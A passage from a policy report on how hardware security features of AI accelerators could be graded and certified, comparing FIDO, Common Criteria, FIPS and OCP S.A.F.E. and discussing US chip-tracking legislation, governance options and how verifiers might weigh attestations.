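| Companies avoiding fees or reports | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in license checks | Secure boot and signed firmware |
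| Well-funded groups outside government | Measuring power use or emissions, voltage glitches | Hardware that makes evasion cost more than compliance |
| States | Editing circuits, reverse engineering, backdoors added during manufacture | Evidence of tampering that inspectors can find |

Ansari thinks existing techniques could in principle handle the company tier. Ansari also thinks that editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for states, and that a backdoor in a whole production run is the more serious threat. The proposed standard resembles that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating rather than relying on unbreakable equipment.

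Inspections can also make up for weaker hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests countering physical attacks with monitoring such as tamper-evident security cameras. Certifying equipment for a particular setting has some precedent. Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* has separate use cases for servers in a physically secure environment and servers with enhanced security requirements.

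This is a good argument for accepting modest grades from a domestic cloud company that welcomes auditors. It is weaker for smuggled chips, which no inspector will visit, and for a treaty between rivals. The guards at a "physically secure" data center may work for its owner, so a certificate that assumes a secure site should specify who must control the guards and cameras.

### Properties to certify separately

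The main proposals involve quite different functions. According to Ansari, a report from the research organization RAND describes licenses that cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when they expire, and groups of chips with fast connections only to one another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which adds a guarantee processor that monitors how the accelerator is used, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. The design would be fully open source, so a scoring system should give no points for secret knowledge of it.

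Evaluators would need to check at least five properties:

- Key protection: whether the owner can extract the attestation key or get the chip to sign false statements with it.
- Firmware integrity: whether the chip runs only approved firmware and refuses to go back to an older version with a known flaw.
- Truthful reporting of use: whether the signed figures match the computing that the chip actually did.
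- Location evidence: whether the chip is where its owner says it is.
- Resistance to tampering: whether the owner can physically bypass a feature, and whether an attempt leaves evidence.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls protection against rollback to older firmware versions critical if rules will change over time. It also says it is unclear how well the H100's confidential computing would withstand an adversary.

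Usage reporting is harder to certify because a well-protected key can still sign a false number. NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Ansari points out that these counters are meant for debugging and accessible through firmware, and rates them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner. A training run also uses many chips, so the system has to combine their counts without counting the same work twice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report on FlexHEG's technical options, uses counting across several accelerators as a worked example.

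Location evidence can rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the signer is at most 1,500 kilometers from the landmark. The owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Some owners would probably welcome location checks, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests they could use location reports to show that nobody has diverted their chips. However, the timing locates only the signing key, so an owner who extracts the key can leave it in a computer near the landmark and ship the chip abroad.

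Tampering tests would depend heavily on the design. FlexHEG has one protective enclosure, which should erase its secrets if someone breaks in. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead spreads small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop an essential part of it. The paper's most ambitious goal is to withstand a state that has the chips and is openly trying to unlock them. According to Ansari, 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would occupy less than 1% of an H100. A laboratory could test defenses against power measurements and glitches, but Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for them.

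The off-switch paper also requires that nobody can use the blocks to stop legitimate work, leak data or alter calculations. Owners would reasonably want independent evidence of this before installing thousands of such chips, so a certification scheme should check it.

### Why one grade would hide too much

A single grade might put two chips with very different weaknesses at the same level. For example, the key in a hypothetical Cedar chip would withstand months of attacks in a specialist laboratory, but the owner's software can reset the chip's usage counters. A hypothetical Dogwood chip counts all its work in a sealed processor, but anyone who measures its power use for a day can extract its key.

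A hospital that wants to keep patient records private would prefer Cedar and would not care about its counters. An agency enforcing a limit on computing could not rely on either chip, because Cedar's count may be false and the owner can use Dogwood's stolen key to sign any count.

If the lowest grade set the overall level, as in FIPS 140, a chip with a strong key but a weak counter would get a low overall level. But Cedar would also get a poor overall grade because of a function the hospital does not need. An average would be worse, since a good result could offset a disqualifying one.

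Separate grades still need to take account of how the properties depend on one another. For location,

strength of location evidence = the lower of key protection and the timing method

The same reasoning applies to usage reports, which also depend on the firmware and the counters.

The properties are unlikely to improve at the same pace either. The FlexHEG technical report describes separate development projects for the enclosure, the guarantee processor and an accurate record of the computation. Ansari judges that location checks in software are close to deployment, while metering on the chip still needs research. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop such mechanisms. According to Ansari, the report allowed another 4 years for widespread deployment. A scheme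 that waited for every property to earn a good grade would leave verifiers without help for years.

### An accelerator in FIDO's table

The FIDO Alliance draft of May 2026 has a table of example platforms. Three rows resemble parts of an AI server:

| Example platform | Default level | Possible level with an existing certification |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with memory in a socket | L2 | L2+ or L3 |
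| Phone chip with processor and memory dies in one package | L2 | L2+ or L3 |
| Chip with strong memory encryption and integrity protection | L2 | L3 or L3+ |

Data center GPUs such as the H100 keep their main memory outside the processor die but inside the same package, so the phone chip is the closest match. Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory and might fit the last row if they also reliably detect altered data. The default level would be L2 in either case.

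An AI chip would not automatically qualify even for L2. Accelerators spend most of their time running customers' programs, so the vendor would have to show that the chip's security functions run in a restricted operating environment that FIDO allows and that is isolated from those programs.

The shared default also hides the fact that connections inside a package are harder to reach than the memory sockets researchers have tapped in attacks on server attestation. L2 does not reflect this difference because it does not require testing it.

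To reach L3, the accelerator would need an outside certification. The most suitable one FIDO accepts is probably the Common Criteria profile for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. A vendor could use it to certify the small security processor that holds the attestation key rather than the whole GPU. That would be good evidence that the key is protected, but it would not cover usage counters elsewhere on the chip.

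Under FIDO's boundary rule, the boundary for usage reporting would have to include the counters, the circuits that carry their values to the security processor, and any firmware that can change them. A vendor could keep the evaluation small by having only the key certified, as long as the certificate did not imply that the usage figures were reliable.

FIDO also excludes cloud services from the boundary. This causes few problems for NVIDIA's cloud verification service, which checks attestations but does not produce them. It is like a website's login server, which FIDO's authenticator levels don't cover either. A chip could therefore be graded on its own, but the service would need a separate audit because a false "pass" would make the chip's security irrelevant.

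Location checks and expiring licenses are harder to fit into assurance levels because they depend partly on outside servers. A laboratory can test whether a chip answers a challenge promptly and refuses a forged license, but it cannot certify the whole function from the chip alone, because a landmark server may report a false time and a license server may issue licenses to the wrong people. A certificate for either feature should therefore list the services the feature depends on and who audits them.

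### Existing hardware reviews

Some existing schemes could provide part of the evidence, much as companion programs do for FIDO:

| Scheme | What it reviews | Who reviews it | What becomes public | Data center AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Firmware, and sometimes physical resistance | Approved security companies | A short report, if the vendor agrees | AMD tried out a report for its MI300X |
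| Common Criteria | A product against its security target | A laboratory and a certification body | Certificate and report | Apparently none |
| FIPS 140-3 | The component that performs cryptography | A laboratory and a US–Canadian government program | Certificate and security policy | NVIDIA's H100 |
| SESIP | Chips and software for connected devices | A laboratory and a certification body | Certificate | Unclear |
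| PSA Certified | The root of trust in chips for connected devices | A laboratory and a certification body | Certificate | Unclear |

The best match for AI chips is S.A.F.E., from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that develops shared designs for data center hardware. Bryankel (2023), in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, explains that cloud companies used to commission their own audits and keep the results private. Microsoft and Google worked with OCP on a common process with public results. AMD was among the first to prototype a public report, for its MI300X accelerators.

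Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson's *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (2025) describes three scopes of security review. Scope 1 covers flaws in a single component, Scope 2 adds the interactions between components, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. In one recent review, their team injected faults into a device's main chip to try to get past secure boot, and soon showed that such attacks were plausible. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) lists the root of trust and long-term secrets among the parts that may need Scope 3, so Scope 3 is the most relevant to key protection.

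OCP S.A.F.E. reports would suit automatic checks. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, each is a signed, machine-readable file that identifies the reviewed firmware by its hash. A verifier could compare that hash with the chip's attestation to learn whether anyone had reviewed the firmware the chip was running. A hash identifies firmware more precisely than the version numbers FIDO uses. Reviewers score physical flaws with JIL, the family of methods on which FIDO's smartcard table is based.

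However, S.A.F.E. has no pass or fail, and the vendor decides whether to publish a report. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* explains that a device can still get a logo and a place on OCP's list of approved products. A hurried buyer might mistake these for a pass. The review also starts from a threat model that the vendor may supply. If that model assumes a trustworthy owner, the reviewers may never try the attacks that worry a regulator. A related OCP standard, S.O.L.I.D., could help with this. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* reports that the standard, released in January 2026, sets security requirements for particular types of device, which S.A.F.E. had lacked.

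Caliptra, which often comes up in the same discussions, is a design, not a certification scheme. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* introduces it as an open-source root of trust, developed with experts from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. NCC Group has reviewed its startup code and firmware under S.A.F.E. A chip with Caliptra therefore starts from a design that outsiders have examined, but the vendor could still connect it badly to the rest of the chip.

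NVIDIA's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate at level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA obtain it. At that level, the standard mainly requires that physical tampering leave visible signs. The certificate is useful evidence about the GPU's cryptography, but FIPS 140-3 doesn't test whether a chip reports its usage or location accurately.

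FIPS 140 validation is also slow for a market that releases new chips so often. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, the H100's testing began on 22 February 2024, and it was still listed alongside entries from July 2025, more than 16 months later. At the end of November 2026, NIST's *IUT List* showed 225 modules in laboratory testing, none of them identifiable as a data center AI accelerator. That list leaves out products at later stages, such as the security controller for NVIDIA's Vera server CPU, which had been under government review since September, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. FIDO does not yet accept FIPS 140-3 as a companion program, but its draft requirements mention it as a possible future one.

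NVIDIA has also been through a Common Criteria evaluation for its DRIVE OS Virtualization Software, a hypervisor for computers in cars (TrustCB, 2026). The certificate shows that NVIDIA can manage the process, but it provides no evidence about the company's data center GPUs.

SESIP and PSA Certified both have graded levels, and testing at the higher levels includes physical attacks. SESIP adapts Common Criteria to components of connected devices, and Arm founded PSA Certified with several testing laboratories. Their methods might work for the small security processor inside an accelerator. None of the schemes in the table, including these two, has a standard test for whether a large GPU reports its work accurately. A certification program for AI chips would have to write its own tests for usage and location.

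### An illustrative scale

Instead of a single mixed scale like FIDO's, an AI chip scheme could give each property a number for the strength of its design and a letter for the depth of testing. The following version is only an illustration, and no organization uses it:

| Design | Attacker it should stop | Testing | What an independent laboratory did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner who controls all the server's software | A | Read the design documents |
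| 2 | Owner who also opens the server and probes its circuit boards | B | Also inspected the code and chip design, and attacked the software |
| 3 | Owner who also opens the chip's package in a specialist laboratory | C | Also attacked sample chips physically |

The Cedar chip might receive these grades:

| Property | Grade |
|---|---|
| Key protection | 3C |
| Firmware integrity | 2B |
| Reporting of use | 1A |
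| Location evidence | 2A |
| Resistance to tampering | 2C |

Its location feature has an ambitious design that no laboratory has attacked. A rival with a 1C for location would have a less ambitious design but much better evidence that it works. The reporting grade is low for both design and evidence. The laboratory read in the documents that the owner's software would be kept away from the counters, but it never checked the code meant to do this.

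The letters give little indication of how hard the laboratory tried, so each certificate should also state how many person-days and sample chips the laboratory used. An owner who assigns ten engineers to an attack for a year can spend more than 2,000 person-days, compared with at most 40 in FIDO's L1+ test. No vendor is likely to pay for testing on that scale, but a verifier who saw the figures would know not to treat a short test as proof that a determined owner will fail. The certificate could also include an estimate of the work needed to repeat the best attack on another chip.

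*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says most high-performance chips appear to lack important security practices, such as having leading outside experts try to break them. It also warns that a flawed security feature could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Testing should therefore start before mass production, when a laboratory that attacks samples might find the flaw while the vendor can still change the design.

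## Who could run a certification scheme across chip vendors

Vendors joined FIDO voluntarily, largely because certification helped them sell authenticators. Most of their reasons for joining are weaker for AI chips:

| Incentive | For authenticators | For AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' requirements | Login services and employers can insist on certified models | Weak unless a government or a large cloud company insists |
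| Interoperability | A key must work with other companies' browsers and websites | Weak, since customers mostly use each vendor's own software |
| Shared mark | Makes a little-known vendor more credible | Of little use to buyers who negotiate directly with the vendor |
| Cheap entry level | $6,000 for a member at L1 | The fee would be trivial, but disclosure and delay would not |

The closest thing to a buyers' requirement for AI chips is OCP S.A.F.E., the hardware reviews that Microsoft and Google helped set up. But cloud companies want chips that resist outside attackers, and have no commercial reason to ask for chips that resist their own administrators. Some also design their own chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which makes them vendor, buyer and owner. Only their customers or a government could press them to have those chips independently graded.

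Verifiers also have less bargaining power than websites. A bank that rejects one model of security key inconveniences a few customers, who can buy another. A verifier that rejected NVIDIA's GPUs would reject much of the world's AI computing, so NVIDIA could probably ignore a scheme that no government backed. But a scheme that four or five vendors joined would cover most AI chips outside China.

A government can create the missing demand by making certification a condition of sale. The EU is doing something similar for digital identity wallets, so wallet providers need certification whether or not it helps their marketing. EU rules call for the hardware that protects a wallet's keys to pass an evaluation comparable to AVA_VAN.5, the highest Common Criteria grade for resistance to attack.

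A dominant vendor can also impose conditions. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 30 that NVIDIA would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its monitoring software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. This gives NVIDIA's customers a strong incentive to join, but it provides no independent evidence of how easily they could deceive the software.

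### US law in December 2026

The US government is interested in AI chip security mainly because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. As of December 4, 2026, Congress was close to enacting a requirement to verify where exported chips are.

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach three chip bills to the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bills have a good chance of becoming law, but the negotiators had not yet released the final text.

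The AI Overwatch Act would block exports of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

The official title of the original bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), directed the Commerce Department to "issue standards" for chip security mechanisms. Standards could have been a first step toward certification. A detailed later version is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defense bill in June. It would let Commerce choose among several mechanisms:

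- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, which the text calls "attestations" although no chip signs them
- location checks, in which the chip answers a trusted landmark server
- other methods that give Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips

Commerce could therefore comply without requiring any chip to report its location. The inspections may also be easy to evade, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. For this reason, Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice.

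Huizenga's text contains no certification scheme, accredited laboratories or graded levels. Its nearest equivalent is an assessment that Commerce must repeat every year for several years. Each time, Commerce must estimate the cost of tampering with chips "at-scale", which is close to the effort of repeating an attack in an attack-potential score. Commerce could also require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, but it would have to match the mechanism to the risk without the help of grades.

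If Congress passed this version in December 2026, the final rule would be due by December 2027 and the first estimate of tampering costs by December 2028. Stronger mechanisms based on that assessment might not become mandatory until late 2030.

The amendment also has a narrow scope. It does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need new hardware, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. It excludes CPUs, even though researchers used a stolen CPU attestation key to fake protected GPU computing. A certification scheme that used the amendment's product list would leave out CPUs too.

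Commerce would also need more staff to run such a scheme. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version a House committee approved in March would require the equivalent of ten additional employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes nothing for examining chip designs.

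The dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible shows why independent evaluation would be useful. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, who said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing. Even if Foster's account is accurate, NVIDIA's ability to build the feature doesn't show that it would withstand attack by a hostile owner.

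### Three ways to run a scheme

An industry alliance, a government or a group of governments that accept one another's certificates could run a scheme for AI chips. Responsibilities would probably fall roughly as follows:

| | Industry alliance | National or allied scheme | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Vendors | Vendors pay the laboratories, and taxpayers cover some of the oversight | Vendors pay once, in the country that certifies the chip |
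| Who sees designs | The laboratory, while alliance staff see its report | The laboratory and, if it asks, the government agency | The certifying country's laboratory and agency |
| Who can revoke | The alliance | The agency | The certifying country, though others can stop accepting the certificate |
| Who is liable for a failure | The vendor, within its contracts | The vendor, unless the law also makes the agency liable | The vendor, under each country's law |

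An alliance could start soonest because it needs no legislation, and vendors from several countries can join on equal terms. FIDO shows that competitors can share a scheme and that relying parties will use it without a promise of compensation. But FIDO has many members, while an AI chip alliance might have only a few vendors. If four vendors ran it under a two-thirds voting rule, any two of them could block a stricter test, so customers and independent researchers would need votes too.

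Even with those votes, an alliance suits a hospital better than it suits an agency. The hospital and the vendor both want the chip to protect patient records. An agency may want the chip to resist the vendor's largest customers, and selling such a chip could lose the vendor some of their business. An agency would also want to read the evaluation reports, which FIDO keeps confidential.

A government can insist on seeing designs, buy sample chips without warning the vendor and make a certificate a condition of export. The United States could do much of this alone, because NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon are all American. But the US government wants American chips to sell abroad, and might hesitate to downgrade a product worth billions of dollars. Foreign customers may also worry that it would keep quiet about a flaw its intelligence agencies could use. Bringing in allies would ease both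 concerns, since a laboratory in another country would have less reason to protect an American vendor.

The work can also be split, with vendors and researchers writing the test methods, accredited laboratories doing the evaluations, and a government requiring the certificates and revoking them. This is probably the best arrangement for export controls, because it draws on the industry's knowledge without letting vendors decide what happens when a chip fails. The EU's certification scheme divides the work similarly. Under its rules (EUR-Lex, consolidated version, 2025), a laboratory records its findings, verdicts and reasons in a technical report, and a separate certification body issues the certificate.

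### How far countries accept each other's certificates

Mutual recognition spares vendors from repeating an evaluation in every country. The best-known example is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), whose current version dates from 2014. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, it mainly covers product certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that several countries have developed with industry, and product certificates up to EAL2, the second-lowest of seven evaluation assurance levels. A certificate may also include requirements for fixing flaws.

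EAL2 includes only AVA_VAN.2, while FIDO requires at least AVA_VAN.3 for L3. So unless a collaborative profile covered AI chips, the arrangement would not oblige any country to accept a foreign certificate for the resistance to physical attack that matters most against a chip's owner. Countries could still choose to accept one.

The low ceiling makes sense because evaluators at EAL2 rely heavily on documents and fairly simple tests, so two competent laboratories should reach similar results. At higher levels, the result depends on how skilled the laboratory's testers are at attacking the product, and a foreign government can't easily judge that skill from a certificate.

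The EU goes much further with its own scheme, known as EUCC. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets two levels, and a certificate from one member state counts in all of them:

| | CCRA | EUCC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments in and beyond Europe | EU member states |
| Ordinary certificates | Recognized up to EAL2 | "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
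| Stronger certificates | Recognized only under a collaborative profile | "High" covers AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |

Member states can accept the stronger certificates because they share one set of rules. The regulation forbids vendors to assess themselves and requires certification bodies to review one another's work. It also builds on SOG-IS (2010), an older agreement among European governments that already had special rules for certain technical domains, in which laboratories use common methods for difficult attacks.

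Recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) name two technical domains that are widely used at the top grades, AVA_VAN.4 and 5: smartcards and similar devices, and hardware with protective enclosures. The small security processor in a GPU might fit the smartcard domain, but the circuits that count the GPU's work probably would not. Key protection would therefore gain recognition at these grades sooner than usage reports.

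A verifier that relied on EUCC would also need to check more than a certificate's "high" rating, because that rating covers both the evidence FIDO accepts for L3 and the stronger evidence it requires for L3+.

Recognition is weakest where national security is involved. An apparently earlier version of the CCRA, published by Common Criteria, let a country decline a certificate for uses involving classified information. A government checking a rival's AI data centers would probably want the same freedom. Recognition would then save money on ordinary purchases, while each country's own experts would handle the hardest cases.

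A country can join a certification scheme without having a laboratory that can attack advanced chips. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, which accepts certificates but does not issue them. Countries that host data centers but design no chips could join an AI chip scheme in the same way.

Governments can also begin with a small agreement. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, publishes one that covers French and German certificates from evaluations with a fixed time limit and commits the two countries' agencies to building trust in each other's technical judgment. Fixed-time evaluations may suit AI chips, since vendors replace the chips too quickly for long evaluations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) also helps with frequent releases by adding rules for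 certifying a series of related products.

### Vendors that stay outside

FIDO could serve both American and Chinese vendors. Feitian Technologies, a Beijing company, was the first to have a product certified at L2. It wanted its keys to work with the same websites as Yubico's, so both companies benefited from a common scheme.

AI chip vendors increasingly sell in separate markets. Huawei sells its Ascend chips mainly in China. NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, although its less advanced chips still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter. Neither company would gain many customers from the other country's approval.

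A scheme could still list Huawei's chips as "not certified", much as FIDO's metadata file does for some authenticators. The entry would keep buyers from mistaking an unknown chip for a tested one. An agency enforcing a limit on computing could also use it, for example by assuming that an uncertified chip runs at full capacity all year unless inspectors find otherwise. An honest owner would then have a reason to prefer a certified chip.

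However, the entry would not show whether the chip is weak or has just never been tested by a laboratory. If the vendor did not supply a root certificate, the verifier could not use the entry to check the chip's attestations. The entry also would not help anyone find an undeclared data center, because chips there would send no attestations to the agency.

If too many vendors stay outside a scheme, the rules for those inside it could weaken. Huizenga would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left a problem with foreign chips they didn't cover, which other export controls had not solved. The waiver is understandable, because a strict rule achieves little if customers switch to chips without the feature. But as Chinese vendors sell more chips abroad, American vendors will have a stronger case for a waiver.

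### Why a rival might reject the list

Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected in July to the three measures now attached to the defense bill. A government that sees US chip controls as a weapon against it is unlikely to let the United States decide which chips are trustworthy.

The Chinese government would also have practical reasons to refuse a list signed in the United States. Whoever signs the list can delay a warning about a flaw in a friendly vendor's chip or revoke a rival vendor's certificate during a trade dispute. A Chinese vendor that applied for a high grade would have to show its designs to a laboratory that might pass weaknesses to a foreign intelligence agency. The US government would have similar doubts about a list signed in Beijing.

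A digital signature settles none of this, because it cannot show that the publisher judged the chip fairly.

### Several lists instead of one

Rival governments may not need to share a single list. Each scheme could sign its own file in a common format, using the same identifiers for chips and firmware, and each verifier could decide which files to trust. Web browsers already work in much the same way. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each maintain a list of the certificate authorities they accept, and most large authorities appear on all four.

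A hospital could follow the list its own government recommends. A cloud company with customers in several countries might buy only chips that are rated highly on two lists. If one scheme published a warning before the others, any verifier that read several files would receive it. Competition might also expose a scheme that graded too generously, since a rival would have a strong incentive to publish an attack on a chip it had approved.

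Disagreements would be harder to resolve under a treaty. Suppose an American scheme grades the hypothetical Cedar chip 3C for key protection, and a Chinese scheme grades it 1A because its laboratory has seen only the public documents. If the treaty always used the lower grade, either country could shut out the other's chips by refusing to test them properly. If it always used the higher grade, each country could clear its own chips whatever grade the other gave them.

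The treaty could instead require each scheme to publish, with every grade, how thoroughly it tested the chip. It could also give each side the right to pick samples from the other's production line and attack them in its own laboratory. A low grade without testing to support it would then have little credibility, but a successful attack would count even if a rival carried it out.

Separate lists would cost more because vendors might pay for two evaluations of the same chip. Vendors might also show their designs to two sets of laboratories, and a vendor with a weak chip could look for the most lenient scheme. A shared scheme is therefore better for sales among allies. For sales between rivals, the extra evaluations may be worth paying for, because each government will trust its own laboratory's results more than a certificate from the other side.

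## How a verifier could weigh evidence from chips at different levels

A website assesses one login device at a time, but an agency checking AI chips may have to assess a whole data center with hardware from several vendors. The agency needs a record of how much to trust each chip model's attestations and a rule for combining them.

### A record for one chip model

FIDO's metadata entry is a good starting point for the record. This invented example covers the hypothetical Cedar chip and uses the illustrative grades from earlier, in which the number describes the attacker the design should stop and the letter describes the depth of testing:

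```
 1  vendor: Northgate            model: Cedar
 2  record: 14                   validUntil: 2027-03-31
 3  firmware: 7 to 9
 4  attestationRoots: MIIC1jCC...
 5  keyProtection: 3C
 6  firmwareIntegrity: 2B
 7  useReporting: 1A
 8  locationEvidence: 2A         dependsOn: landmark servers
 9  tamperResistance: 2C
10  status: ROLLBACK_POSSIBLE    2026-09-14  firmware: 7
      affects: firmwareIntegrity, useReporting
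11  status: UPDATE_AVAILABLE     2026-10-20  firmware: 8
      resolves: line 10          installedChips: yes
```

Line 2 gives the grades an expiry date, which FIDO's certificates lack. After that date, a verifier should treat the grades as unknown rather than failed, since nobody has found anything wrong with the chip.

Line 3 sets a maximum firmware version. FIDO's certifications carry forward to later firmware, but here version 10 has no grade until an evaluator has reviewed it. An owner who promptly installs an urgent fix would therefore lose the grade, so the scheme would need a quick way to issue provisional grades.

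Line 10 lists the properties that the flaw affects, so a hospital that needs only key protection can keep using the chip even if an agency that relies on usage reports has to stop. Line 11 states which warning the update resolves and whether chips already in use can install it. FIDO's format includes neither detail, and the iShield case showed how misleading that omission can be.

### What existing formats can carry

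The IETF has three formats that could hold parts of this record. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a signed message about one device. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) supplies reference values and endorsements to a verifier. A third format, still a draft, records the verifier's conclusions.

| Field | EAT | CoRIM | Draft on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but later documents must define the details |
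| Firmware range | Only the current version | Minimum version or particular firmware hashes | No |
| Root certificates | No | Yes | No |
| Level for each feature | Link to a certificate | Only with an added definition | Broad categories, none for use or location |
| Status reports | No | Corrected records, but no history of warnings | Current warnings only |
| Expiry | Of the message | Yes | Not defined |

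*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* defines fields for a device's maker, model, software version and coordinates, among others. It leaves the security of those fields to the vendor, so a chip with a 1A for location could report the same coordinates as a chip with a 3C. A verifier can add a link to a "Digital Letter of Approval", a document describing a certification the device has received, but the recipient would have to read the document to find the grade for each feature.

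EAT's debugging field would be useful to an agency. It has five settings. Under the one called "disabled permanently", the manufacturer can still turn debugging back on. Only the strictest setting, "disabled fully and permanently", rules that out.

CoRIM is the closest match for the whole record. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) allows for certification data that applies only if the device's evidence meets certain conditions. A scheme could therefore attach Cedar's grades to specific firmware, and the verifier would apply them only to chips that attest to running it. Several organizations can sign the same record. Employees of NVIDIA and Huawei are among the five people who wrote the draft, so rival companies may find it easier to agree on a format than on who should sign the list.

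CoRIM has no standard field for an assurance level, so someone would have to define one in a profile, a published supplement to the format. Verifier software must reject the whole record if it doesn't recognize the profile. This is safer than FIDO's rule that servers ignore unknown statuses. However, every change to a profile requires a new identifier, so even a small revision could leave older software with no usable record.

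All vendors would also need to use the same profile for grades, or "2B" could mean different things for different chips. Some profiles for a single vendor's technology exist in draft, such as *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026). Single-vendor profiles work for reference values, which a verifier never compares across vendors. For the evidence itself, *An EAT Profile for Device Attestation* proposes a common format for devices attached to a protected virtual machine, including GPUs.

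The draft *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) covers eight aspects of a device, including its hardware, configuration and loaded software. For each aspect, the verifier affirms that the device is trustworthy, warns about it, advises against trusting it or makes no claim. Keeping the aspects separate avoids the problems of a single overall grade. Future documents could add aspects for usage reporting and location.

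The draft encodes each conclusion as a whole number from −128 to 127. These numbers are only codes, so averaging them would give a verifier a meaningless result. For example, 2 and −2 both represent an affirming conclusion, while 96 and 97 represent different reasons for distrust.

### Three rules for one data center

Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips from three vendors, and an agency wants to know how far it can rely on their usage reports. The grades and weights are invented:

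| Vendor | Chips | Grade for reporting of use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 3C | 0.99 |
| B | 30,000 | 2B | 0.9 |
| C | 10,000 | 1A | 0.5 |

The simplest rule is a minimum level, like the fixed thresholds some login policies use. If the agency requires 2B, it accepts the reports from A and B, which cover 90,000 chips, and disregards C's. This is easy to audit, but some of the evidence from C's chips is probably good. The agency also has to set separate minimums for the number and the letter, because a 3A chip has a more ambitious design than a 2B chip but has undergone less testing.

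A second rule sets a higher minimum when the stakes are higher. The agency might accept 1A for a routine annual return, which lets it use all 100,000 reports. It might require 3C before allowing a training run close to a legal limit, which leaves only A's 60,000. Lundblade and colleagues give a similar example from payments, where a service that partially trusts a device allows transactions only up to a certain amount. The agency would have to judge the stakes by the owner's total computing, because otherwise the owner could split a large run into several small ones that each face the lower minimum.

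The third rule gives every report a weight:

weighted count = (60,000 × 0.99) + (30,000 × 0.9) + (10,000 × 0.5) = 59,400 + 27,000 + 5,000 = 91,400

This uses evidence from every chip, and a vendor that improves its product slightly gets some credit. However, the agency has to be careful about what it does with the missing 8,600. If it is enforcing a limit on computing, it cannot leave them out, since those are the chips whose owner might be hiding something. Suppose every chip reports running at 10% of capacity. A cautious agency would accept that figure for 91,400 chips and assume that the other 8,600 run at full capacity:

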